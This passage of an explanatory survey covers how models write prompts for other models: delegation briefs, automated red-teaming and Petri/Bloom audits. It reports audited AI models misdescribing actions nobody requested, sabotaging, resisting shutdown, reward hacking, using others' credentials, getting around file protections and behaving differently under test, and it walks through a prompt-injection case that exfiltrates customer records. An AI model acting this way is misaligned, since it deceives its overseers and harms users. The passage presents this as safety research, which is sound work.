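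Delegation sometimes helped. It improved Qwen's score in six of eight tests when the model had to delegate, and Claude did better with it on recent economic growth figures. The jobs were also small enough for one agent to handle easily, which may explain why the results look so different from Anthropic's. Subagents can help more when there is a lot to read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compared 600 runs in which agents had to use subagents with 600 in which they could not. The agents that used subagents read a larger share of the material, but they still gave misleading accounts of reviews they had not finished.

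A brief can also fail by leaving something out. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build working AI agents, examined failures to handle files attached to a request. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the lead agent had the name of the field that held the attachment but did not pass it to the subagent writing the code, even though it had been instructed to "include relevant context". The true rate is probably higher, because the count excludes cases in which the lead agent passed the name on too late. On a regulatory compliance task, the affected builds scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the others.

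One remedy is to stop relying on the lead agent to copy information into its briefs. *Harness as a Language* (2026) describes a system that stores everything an agent has seen, including the user's prompt, and lets the next agent read it. In one run, an agent at the end of 65 successive delegations could still search the full history and answer correctly. In a comparison system, each agent had to copy the user's prompt into the next brief. The user had asked the agents to search earlier lectures before answering quiz questions, but that system's agents did not do so in any run on this task.

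### A brief that drops a constraint

Suppose a user asks for a slide deck based on the company's annual report, with three constraints. It must have at most ten slides, use only audited figures and not name any customers. The lead agent gives one subagent the section on complaints, with this brief:

> Summarize the main customer complaints in the attached report for two slides. Give one example of each. Use only audited figures.

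The subagent returns a summary that includes, as one example, a named dairy that waited eleven weeks for a repair. Another agent puts the summary on a slide, and the board sees the customer's name. The lead agent's brief didn't say to leave out customers' names, and its request for examples made a breach more likely. Checking the summary against the brief would not reveal the problem, because the summary meets every requirement in the brief.

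A corrected brief could read:

> Objective: Summarize the main customer complaints in the attached annual report, for two slides in a longer deck.
>
> Output: One sentence and one anonymous example for each complaint, with page numbers.
>
> Sources: Use only the attached report, and only audited figures.
>
> Boundaries: Do not name customers or include details that would identify them. Other agents are covering the rest of the report.
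>
> If you cannot find or open something, report that and do not guess.
>
> The user's full request: "Make a deck from this annual report. Ten slides at most, audited figures only, and don't name any customers."

Including the original request adds only a few words and could help the subagent notice a mistake in the rest of the brief. The lead agent should also compare the finished deck with that request, since no single subagent can check a constraint on the whole deck, such as the ten-slide limit.

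The categories in *AppSci-Bench* help find the cause if a name still gets through. If the user never mentioned customers' names, the lead agent should perhaps have asked. If the user mentioned them but the brief didn't, the fault is in the hand-off. If the brief included the user's rule about names and the subagent broke it, a better brief may not help.

### Training models to delegate

Researchers have also begun to train lead agents. *AOrchestra* (2026) fine-tunes a model on records of expert delegation to choose each subagent's task, context and tools. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) trains its lead model, first on a stronger model's examples and then by reinforcement learning, to choose between answering directly and splitting up the work, since delegating a simple question can make the answer worse.

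*E³-Orch* (2026) trains only the lead agent, much as RLPE trained only its prompt writer. It rewards good results, low cost and complete plans, where "complete" means that the plan is well formed and the other agents can carry it out. The brief that left out customers' names would count as complete, so, as with a prompt optimizer, the score for the final result has to depend on whether the result meets the user's constraints.

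### When one agent's message becomes another's instruction

A subagent often can't tell which parts of a brief came from the user. In the first slide-deck brief, the user set the rule about audited figures and the lead agent added the request for examples, but nothing in the brief distinguished them. If the two had conflicted, the subagent would not have known which to follow.

Responsibility becomes unclear for the same reason. The subagent that searched for the song answered the question it received. The lead agent wrote the wrong question, but the system's designers had decided that the subagent would see only the brief. An agent can't be held accountable the way an employee can, so the people who design and run such a system need records of where each instruction came from.

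A subagent's report should inform the lead agent, but the lead agent reads it as text in its context and may follow a line such as "now delete the old files" as an instruction. Such a line may come from a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something a model will read, such as a web page. If a subagent copies those instructions into its report, the lead agent may mistake them for the subagent's own advice.

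OpenAI gives the example of an agent that can read a company's customer records and search the web. An attacker hides text on a web page instructing the agent to include a customer's record in its next search, which sends the record to the attacker. OpenAI recommends doing the public research first and then using the private data in a separate step without web access. Even if the hidden instruction survives in the notes from the first step, the agent in the second step can't send the record through a web search.

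Agents can also take orders from an agent that nobody put in charge. METR, an outside evaluator, investigated a July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents meant to work in isolation accepted assignments from another agent and often passed parts of them on. In 9 of 30 sampled cases, an agent had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

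An agent that receives such an assignment third-hand can't tell from the message alone whether any person approved it. Developers can reduce the danger by giving each agent only the tools and access its part of the job requires, so that a message from another agent can't give it new powers. For example, the subagent summarizing complaints needs to read the annual report but doesn't need to be able to email the board.

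## Generating prompts to test another model

A model can write prompts meant to make another model fail, so that developers find that model's faults before users do. This differs from a lead agent's brief, which is meant to help another model succeed, and from prompt optimization, which sometimes exposes faults such as reward hacking as a side effect.

People have long written such tests by hand, but they miss some faults. In 2016 Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after hostile users got it to post racist and sexual messages. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues argued that human testers are too expensive and cover too little ground to catch every oversight like this. One collection they used for comparison, written by paid testers, had 2,598 opening questions. If a fault appears once in 10,000 such questions, asking 2,598 has about a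 23% chance of revealing it, while asking half a million would reveal it about 50 times.

Perez and colleagues had Gopher, a DeepMind model, write half a million questions for a chatbot built on the same model. The metaprompt was just "List of questions to ask someone:" and the number 1. A smaller model that they had trained to recognize offensive text flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%). Other tests found faults that a human tester might not have thought to look for, such as the chatbot giving a real hospital's phone number as its own.

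They also trained the writer model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies. The share of questions that did so rose to over 40%, but most of the questions now exploited the same weakness, with 78% containing the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

### Starting from the behavior

Perez and colleagues generated questions and looked at what went wrong. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) started with a behavior instead. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, they trained a model, the investigator, to write natural prompts that lead the target model to show that behavior. The behavior can be producing an exact text or matching a description, such as "supports the belief that red makes bulls angry". For descriptions, another model, the verifier, checks whether the target's reply fits.

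For an exact text y, the investigator looks for a prompt x that makes p(y | x), the probability that the target produces y after x, as high as possible. The obvious solution is "Repeat after me:" followed by y, which reveals almost nothing about the target. Li and colleagues therefore added two terms to the objective:

objective = E[log p(y | x)] + β₁ × diversity − β₂ × unnaturalness

Diversity measures how widely the investigator varies its prompts, and unnaturalness measures how improbable their wording is according to the target model. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much each matters. Training has three stages:

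1. The researchers run ordinary prompts through the target and record its replies. They then train the investigator on the same pairs in reverse, so that it learns to guess the prompt from the reply. Such pairs are easy to produce, and one experiment used a million.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each behavior. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, makes it favor the prompts that work best.
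3. The researchers repeat the second stage but penalize prompts like those from earlier rounds. This step adapts the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, an optimization method from 1956. With repetition penalized, the investigator found other strategies, such as opening with a heading or a table of facts from which the text would follow.

The penalty was needed. In a test on web text, the second stage reduced diversity from 0.897 to 0.400, while the combined investigators from all rounds reached 1.432. Their best prompts also worked better than the best from the second stage alone.

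Given a description of a behavior, one model writes a reply that fits it, and another then writes a prompt likely to produce that reply. Writing the prompt directly from the description worked much less well.

Li and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 8B with 3,600 descriptions based on common misconceptions. The investigator models got Llama to support the misconception in 85.2% of cases, counting the best of 25 prompts for each description. They also succeeded with 80.7% of 3,804 descriptions of aberrant behavior taken from a psychiatric manual, such as trying to suppress intrusive thoughts through repetitive actions. The first training stage alone had reached 81.7% and 75.5%, so the later stages added only a few percentage points.

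Some of the prompts were innocent. One was a question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and the target replied that the cape's color helps to stimulate the bull's instinct to attack. Other successes are more doubtful. To get support for the belief that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, an investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target replied as if it were true. Many readers would call that fiction, not a factual error. The target and the verifier were both Llama-3.1 8B, so the model was in effect grading its own replies.

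### Audits over many turns

A single prompt can't show how an agent behaves halfway through a long job. To test that by hand, someone has to invent a company, write its emails, build the agent's tools and read everything the agent does. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to automate most of this.

A researcher gives Petri a seed instruction, usually a short description of a situation and a behavior to explore. An auditor model turns the instruction into a conversation with the target, the model being tested. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, plays the user and makes up the results whenever the target uses a tool. For example, one built-in seed concerns flattery of a user in a manic episode, and the auditor invents the user and writes all of their messages. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then scores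 the transcript.

Petri's first release included 111 seeds and results for 14 models. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set to 181 seeds and used two auditors and three judges from different developers, producing 1,086 scores for each target. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best overall. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when the simulated user asked. With version 3.0, in May 2026, Anthropic handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that other developers would see the results as neutral. Meridian Labs' documentation for the tool, *Inspect Petri*, lists 38 scoring dimensions and a default limit of 30 turns per audit.

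Petri explores many behaviors, while *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), which is now integrated with it, measures one behavior in depth. Bloom uses models in four steps to analyze a description of the behavior, devise scenarios, play them out with the target and judge the results. Its main output is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that the judge scores at least 7 out of 10 for the behavior. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues published rates for 16 models on four behaviors, including encouraging users' delusions and resisting shutdown.

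The results depend on the judge, so Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts themselves for comparison. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with theirs, where 1 would mean the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. They had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably helped both. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used three judges from other developers and found only moderate agreement among them, between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

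Another check is to plant a behavior and see whether the audit finds it. Gupta and colleagues used hidden system prompts to give a model ten quirks, one at a time, and Bloom clearly separated nine of the altered models from the ordinary one. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage it, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did, so a more secretive model could still escape detection.

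### Can the target tell it is a test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. An artificial scenario can also provoke behavior that would otherwise be rare. In some Petri audits, the model being tested tried to report its fictional company for putting sugar in candy, which suggests it was following the plot of a whistleblower story more than judging whether anyone was harmed.

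For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seeds to be more believable and added a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. Some target models then took less initiative, apparently because they missed opportunities for misbehavior that the new seeds had made less obvious.

But a model can notice a test without mentioning it. Researchers therefore also give a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) raised this rate from 4.6% to 32.8% by giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions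 and code to work from. The target, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not cheat significantly more or less often in the more realistic audits. That is mildly reassuring, although a model might change its behavior only once it is almost certain that nobody is testing it.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had a copy of the target model criticize the auditor's drafts before each turn and choose the most believable version. This raised the realism win rate for all four targets:

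| Target model | Standard Petri | With criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Here the added realism did change what the audits found. Sonnet 4.6 refused when the harm was stated openly in a crude audit, but often went along when the same harm was part of routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the realistic audits, because much of its bad behavior in standard audits was drastic action, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer created the extreme situations that triggered it. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of compute for longer audits with many branches, they found worse behavior, but in less believable conversations.

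Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut real programming sessions partway through and had an auditor continue them for up to three exchanges, so they didn't have to invent a setting. The continuations had a realism win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for audits built from scratch. The 42% comes from only ten sessions, and each transcript included the real beginning, which must have made the auditor's part harder to spot. Rates from different studies aren't comparable, because the judges and the real transcripts differ.

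Some situations look like tests no matter how well the auditor stages them. When Kissane and colleagues threatened a target model with shutdown, using real prompts and code alone left the realism win rate near zero. Rewriting the seed alone raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests when the user asked for something harmful.

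### The auditor's habits

A writer model's habits can affect what an audit finds even when they are harder to catch than asking the same question about invisibility thousands of times. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions for Bloom, Grok 4's questions leaned more toward the Democrats than any other model's, while GPT-5's were mostly neutral. In another test, they trained a model to grow increasingly cheerful during a conversation. The altered model scored about six points higher than the ordinary one with the other auditors, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 played the user, so a developer who used only GPT-5 might have missed the quirk.

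An auditor's results also depend on the material it is given. Slater and colleagues measured reward hacking on Petri's scale from 1 to 10. Giving the auditor an outside codebase as inspiration lowered the average score in one pairing of auditor and target from 4.8 to 1.3. In another pairing, giving it transcripts of the target's behavior on a benchmark of impossible programming tasks raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. The benchmark's abstract alone produced most of that increase, so the auditor had mainly needed an idea for a situation in which models cheat, rather than knowledge of the target's weaknesses.

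An auditor that pushes for misbehavior also gets more of it. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study of sabotage by Gemini models, found misbehavior in about 2–3% of simulated runs across 17 scenarios. The rate was as high as 8% when the auditor was instructed to provoke the model.

Using several auditors helps, and so does rewarding variety, as Li and colleagues did. Gupta and colleagues recommend publishing the full configuration with every Bloom result. Human testers are still useful because they probe different weaknesses than models do. In the comparison by Perez and colleagues, 36% of the human testers' questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model's.

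### From failing prompts to a failure rate

One failing prompt is enough to show that a target can fail, provided the judge is right. How often it fails in ordinary use is a separate question. Suppose the bank also runs a chatbot for customers and wants to know how often it agrees with a false claim about fees. A writer model searches for prompts that cause this, and 3 of its 1,000 prompts succeed. The failure rate in ordinary use depends on what customers actually send:

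rate in ordinary use = Σ (share of messages of each type × failure rate on that type)

If all 1,000 prompts came from imaginary customers insisting that a fee is illegal, the 0.3% failure rate applies only to messages like that. Suppose such messages make up 1 in 200 real messages and the chatbot never fails on the others. The overall failure rate is then 0.005 × 0.003 = 0.000015, or 15 failures per million messages instead of 3,000.

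The true rate could also be higher than 0.3%. Perhaps the writer model never mixed two languages in one message, but 2% of real customer messages do, and the chatbot fails on a fifth of those. These failures alone would add 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 to the rate, or 4,000 failures per million messages. We can't tell from the search result which of these cases is true. If the writer model kept revising its most promising prompts, the three failures may not be separate discoveries.

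The same problem affects audits. In Lim and Neo's tests, the share of sessions with the unwanted behavior ranged from 1% to 94%, mostly because of the choice of seed. Each of their three models also did worst on a different seed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most likely to use a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra to get around file protections, and Kimi K3 to treat a question as an order to change something, so even their ranking depends on how many scenarios of each kind the test includes. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend on how many seeds could provoke a behavior, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

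To estimate the real rate, the bank needs a random sample of real messages. Three failures in 1,000 of those would support an estimate of 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.06% to 0.9%. Rarer failures may not appear in such a sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) partly addresses this by estimating how likely each message is to cause the failure, even if it hasn't yet done so. With 1,000 messages, researchers can see how this probability grows from the riskiest 1% to the riskiest 0.1%, and extend the trend to the riskiest message in 100,000. The forecasts are sensitive to the choice of test messages, and the bank still couldn't learn about mixed-language messages from a sample that had none.

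## Deciding what to ask the user

The bank can send its chatbot a thousand test messages in a row, but a model that needs information from its user has to limit its questions, because people will only answer so many.

*A Prompt Pattern Catalog to Enhance Prompt Engineering with ChatGPT* (White, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to make a chatbot question its user, called the flipped interaction pattern. The user states a goal and tells the model to ask questions until it has enough information to act. In the paper's example, ChatGPT questions a developer about a Python application and then writes a script that installs it on Amazon's cloud servers. The user can also set how many questions the model asks at a time, which otherwise might be one or ten.

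For the slide deck, such a prompt could read:

> I need a slide deck based on the attached annual report. Ask me one question at a time until you know who the audience is and what they have to decide. Don't ask about anything the report already answers. Then write an outline.

White and colleagues advise users to put everything they already know they want into the prompt, since the model may otherwise ask about it or guess. They also suggest that users state how much they know about the subject and how many decisions they want to make themselves. They based this advice on trying out prompts on ChatGPT and took no measurements.

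### An interview or a written request?

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model learns more from interviewing a user than from a request the user writes alone. The study recruited 388 people and covered three topics on which people differ: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 interviewed some participants for five minutes. Depending on the group, it asked open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. Other participants wrote a short paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted each person's decisions in new cases, and its score was the probability it gave to the decision the person made.

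The interviews did better than the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better on all three topics, although the test on stealing bread was too small to rule out chance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. The evidence is modest, because there were only 20 to 30 people for each method and topic. The interviewer was also a 2023 model with a simple metaprompt to ask something informative and easy to answer.

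### When a question is worth asking

An instruction to ask questions "until you have enough information" leaves the model to decide what counts as enough. The model could apply a rule from decision theory and ask only if the expected gain from the answer outweighs the drawbacks of asking.

Suppose the chatbot has read the request for a deck and thinks the audience is executives with probability 0.6 and engineers with probability 0.4. A deck for the right audience is worth 10 to the user, and a deck for the wrong one is worth 2. If the chatbot assumes executives, the expected value is:

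0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

If the chatbot guessed engineers, the deck's expected value would be only 5.2, so executives is the better guess. If the chatbot asks and gets a correct answer, the deck will be worth 10. The answer is therefore worth 3.2, and the chatbot should ask if the user's lost time and irritation amount to less than that. If the chatbot were already 95% sure of executives, guessing would give an expected value of 9.6, and the answer would be worth only 0.4.

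The general formula for the value of information is:

value of question q = Σ p(y) × V(after answer y) − V(now)

V is the expected value of the best action available, given what the model believes at that point. The sum runs over the possible answers y, each with probability p(y).

Under the formula, a question's value depends on the stakes as well as the uncertainty. If the user could easily fix a deck made for the wrong audience, so that it was worth 8 instead of 2, guessing would yield 9.2. The question would then be worth 0.8, even though the chatbot would be just as unsure. A question is worth nothing if the chatbot would make the same deck whatever the answer.

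*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns the rule into a procedure. The model estimates how likely each of the user's possible intentions is. For each candidate question, it predicts the possible answers and how each would change those estimates. It asks the question with the highest value after subtracting a penalty for asking, then updates its estimates and repeats. It acts when no question's value exceeds its penalty.

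They tested this on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, choosing flights and online shopping. The following scores are for Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mixture of guessing animals, worth 1 point each, and diagnosing diseases, worth 10. The best alternative is whichever other method did best, such as asking a fixed number of questions or asking until the model reached a set level of confidence, after the researchers had tried nine settings:

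| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

Across all tasks, models and penalties for asking, the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning. At the highest penalty in the table, the model should have asked nothing, but it asked anyway and its score fell below zero. It may have overestimated how much the answers would help, because the rule depends on the model's own probabilities, which were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

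Simply prompting the model to ask when it needed to worked better than a fixed approach, but the results were inconsistent and worse than the rule's. This matters for the flipped interaction pattern, which relies on the same kind of instruction. However, Dong and colleagues made the problem easier by supplying the candidate questions and setting a fixed penalty for each one asked, whereas a real user may find the fifth question much more irritating than the first.

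An agent that guesses wrong can also take an action that nobody can undo. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) therefore proposes that an agent ask only when the answer should both reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and improve its use of tools.

### Why models learn to guess

Chatbots have tended to ask too few questions, and their training is a likely cause. In a common method, human raters compare two replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. A finished deck looks more helpful than the question "Who is this for?" because the raters don't see what the question would have led to. In the example above, they would credit the deck with its 6.8 but give the question no credit for the 10 it makes possible.

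In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) proposed judging a question by the answer that follows it. They simulated several users who sent the same message but wanted different answers. Each user replied to the model's question, and the model then answered. The question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. For example, if six of ten users want a slide deck for executives, making that deck immediately scores 60%, while first asking who the audience is could score 100%. A tie goes to the direct answer, so the model has no reason to ask when it already has enough information.

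The researchers trained three small models this way and tested them on 1,960 questions that people had typed into Google, more than half of them ambiguous. The F1 scores show how well the model's answers matched the ones users wanted:

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, scored on the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
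| Always asks, scored on the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, scored on the later answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The models learned to ask better questions, since looking one exchange ahead added 4 to 6 points, but they were much worse at learning when to ask. The Llama 2 model scored 61.9% on a measure of whether it answered directly when it should, compared with 55.4% for choosing at random equally often.

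The simulated users probably also made asking look more useful than it would be with real people. They knew the correct answer to their own question. Zhang and colleagues rejected replies that contained the answer, but a reply could still hint at it. That might explain why asking also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous questions, from 25.4 to 38.3.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended the idea to longer conversations. For each possible reply m, a model playing the user continues the conversation for a few turns. The reward is then:

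reward(m) = E[task success + interactivity − length penalty]

E is the average over these simulated continuations. Another model rates the interactivity, and the penalty grows with the amount of text the user has to read and write. In one example, a user wants a program that splits a text file into words. The original model assumed that the user also wanted to remove common words such as "the", and the final program was wrong. The trained model first asked about such choices and wrote a correct program.

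Wu and colleagues had 201 people write a document with one of three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the original, one prompted to ask questions, and a trained version. The trained version raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users finished 10.4% faster than those with the original and 15.6% faster than those with the prompted version, which one participant complained "asked me the same questions over and over." Every conversation had to last at least eight turns, so nobody could take the first draft and leave. This probably favored a model that asks questions.

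The trained model also asked more often when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions about short texts, it asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 72.3% of the clear ones directly, while GPT-4o answered 95.6%. If one request in ten were ambiguous, then in 1,000 requests the trained model would ask roughly 53 useful questions and 249 needless ones, and GPT-4o would ask 15 and 40. Whether the extra useful questions are worth it depends on how much each needless one annoys the user.

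### Can models find the missing fact?

A model may know that something is missing but ask about the wrong thing. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this with problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to find how many are left. The model is given a list of questions and has to pick the one about how many eggs Janet started with.

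The best models picked the right question more than 90% of the time on school mathematics, but only about half the time on logic puzzles and on planning how to stack blocks. The results show that solving a problem and asking for what is missing from it are separate skills. One version of Gemini could solve at least one completed version of every logic puzzle, yet picked the right question for only 37.4% of them. A simple search program found nearly all the missing facts in the logic puzzles. The tests ended in March 2025 and current models are far stronger, so the results are weak evidence of how good models are at asking now.

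Newer tests give coding agents an incomplete request and let them question a simulated client. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on real jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent asks as many questions as it likes, and a model playing the client answers from the full requirements. The agent then has to build the software without further help, and passes only if the result meets every test. For two models, the researchers also tried withholding the client and giving the full requirements at the start:

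| Model | No questions | Questions first | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions greatly improved the agents' results, partly because the requests often left out details the tests depended on, such as how to start the program and what output it should produce. But the agents recovered only between half and two thirds of what the full requirements would have given them. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models tested, passing 67% of the tasks after asking questions.

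An agent can also misunderstand the answers it gets. When tested separately on what the client wanted, agents were wrong about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model. It would therefore help if the agent summarized its understanding and let the client correct it before work begins.

In the real conversations behind the tasks, 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. So an agent that asks all its questions at the start may miss requirements that clients mention only later, perhaps after seeing some of the work. Other 2026 tests allow for this by having the simulated user comment throughout the job.

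The client in *SWE-Clar* never gets tired of questions, so an agent loses nothing by asking too many. *ClarEval* (2026), another test for coding agents, penalizes vague and redundant questions on the grounds that one precise question is more useful than ten vague ones.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Figures from actual use are rarer. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on about 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks it also stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%, according to a blog post about the results by Cosmic, a software vendor.

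These are the most common reasons why Claude stopped:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of the stops were mainly about an unclear request. Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Claude could perhaps have asked for some of that information earlier.

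The pattern fits the value-of-information rule, since a complex task has more that can go wrong. It doesn't show that Claude asked the right questions, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary or badly timed. Claude also classified the reasons itself, and product features, such as a mode for planning before writing code, may have affected how often it asked.

### Questions that make the user think

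Teevan's "provocateur" would ask something different, such as "Which of these figures would the board question first?" The answer may not change the slides, so a chatbot that judged questions only by what it learned from the answers would give this one little or no value. The question may still help by making the user think again about the figures.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) reports that in *Don't just tell me, ask me* (2023), people identified logically flawed statements more accurately when an AI system phrased its feedback as questions than when it gave them explanations. But that task is small and has a right answer, unlike most decisions about what to tell a board. *Thinking Is Not Writing* calls for more research on whether questions help people write and revise longer texts. *Critical Inker* (2026) applies Socratic questioning, which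 draws out and tests a person's reasoning, to writing with AI.

Researchers have designed several ways to make such questions hard to skip. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people working from an AI's plan are asked to name its most critical step and consider what would happen if that step failed or changed. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes an assistant that presses students for evidence and raises counterarguments they have missed, but leaves the decision to them.

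An effect that seems to come from the question may come from something else, such as simply slowing down. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) has a good design for separating the two. Two groups of 65 students make the same eight decisions, accepting or rejecting AI suggestions one at a time, but only one group must write a short reason for each decision. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from having to give a reason.

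These questions take more effort to answer than "Who is this for?", so a chatbot should probably save them for decisions that matter and let the user decline. Someone who needs the deck in ten minutes may not want to discuss its premises.

### How questions go wrong

A question is needless if the user has already answered it or if the model would do the same thing whatever the answer was. Before asking, the model should check the conversation and any attached files for the answer, and work out what it would do after each possible reply. When a wrong guess would be easy to fix, it can state its assumption and carry on without asking.

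Developers can also discourage needless questions in training and testing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a simulated user that answers "That is irrelevant" when a question has nothing to do with what the user meant. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), the simulated user responds to a vague request for more details by asking what the assistant needs to know. Tests should include plenty of clear requests, or a model that asks every time will look better than it is.

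Leading questions are harder to notice, because the user's answer looks normal. A user who was thinking of the engineers might still say yes to "Shall I keep it high-level for the executives?", whereas "Who will be in the room?" doesn't suggest an answer. A company can check for leading questions by varying the wording or the order of the options between users and seeing whether the answers change.

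Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing how people judged the test cases after an interview with how others judged them after writing a paragraph. They found no shift, which is reassuring about five-minute interviews. But they compared whole groups, so individual changes in opposite directions could have canceled out, and they did not look for lasting changes.

A list of options can also steer the user by leaving out what they want. Suppose the deck is for customers, but the chatbot offers only executives and engineers. It calculates that the question is worth 3.2, but either answer leads to the wrong deck. The signs of this problem are that users ignore the options and type something else, or pick one and then correct the result. Dong and colleagues limited their models to questions with a fixed set of answers to make the calculation manageable, so their method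 can have this problem. Claude Code can have it too, because its most common reason for stopping is to offer a choice. Adding "something else" to the list helps. When the model has little idea what the user wants, it should start with an open question and offer options later.

Finally, people may make up an answer to a question they have never thought about. In the interview study, a participant who wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk" later accepted one ending in ".edu". On that topic, GPT-4 predicted people's decisions slightly worse when given their written preferences than when given no information about them, although this could be chance.

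A user's guess can be worse than no answer. If a user who doesn't know whether the audience is executives or engineers picks one at random, and the chatbot relies on that answer, the deck has an expected value of 6. The chatbot's own guess would have given an expected value of 6.8 without having to ask the user.

The fault usually shows when a later choice contradicts the answer. Concrete examples can reveal it sooner, because people often recognize what they want more easily than they can describe it. For email addresses, asking people to judge examples was the only kind of interview that clearly did better than having no information. The chatbot could show one slide written for executives and one for engineers, and ask which is closer to what the user wants. It should also accept "I don't know" and treat early answers as provisional.

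Tests with simulated users are likely to miss this fault. The instructions for the simulated user in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* include "You know what you meant", which isn't always true of real users.

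## Suggesting what the user should say next

A suggested message is text that a model or its interface offers the user as the next thing to say. For example, a chatbot that has just made a slide deck may ask "Shall I also write speaker notes?" or show a button that reads "Make it shorter". It doesn't need a reply to finish the deck, whereas it may have needed to ask who the slides were for before making them. The value-of-information rule suits clarifying questions like that one, which are useful because of what the model learns from the answer. It is little help in deciding whether to offer a suggested message, which is useful only if it leads the user to do something worthwhile.

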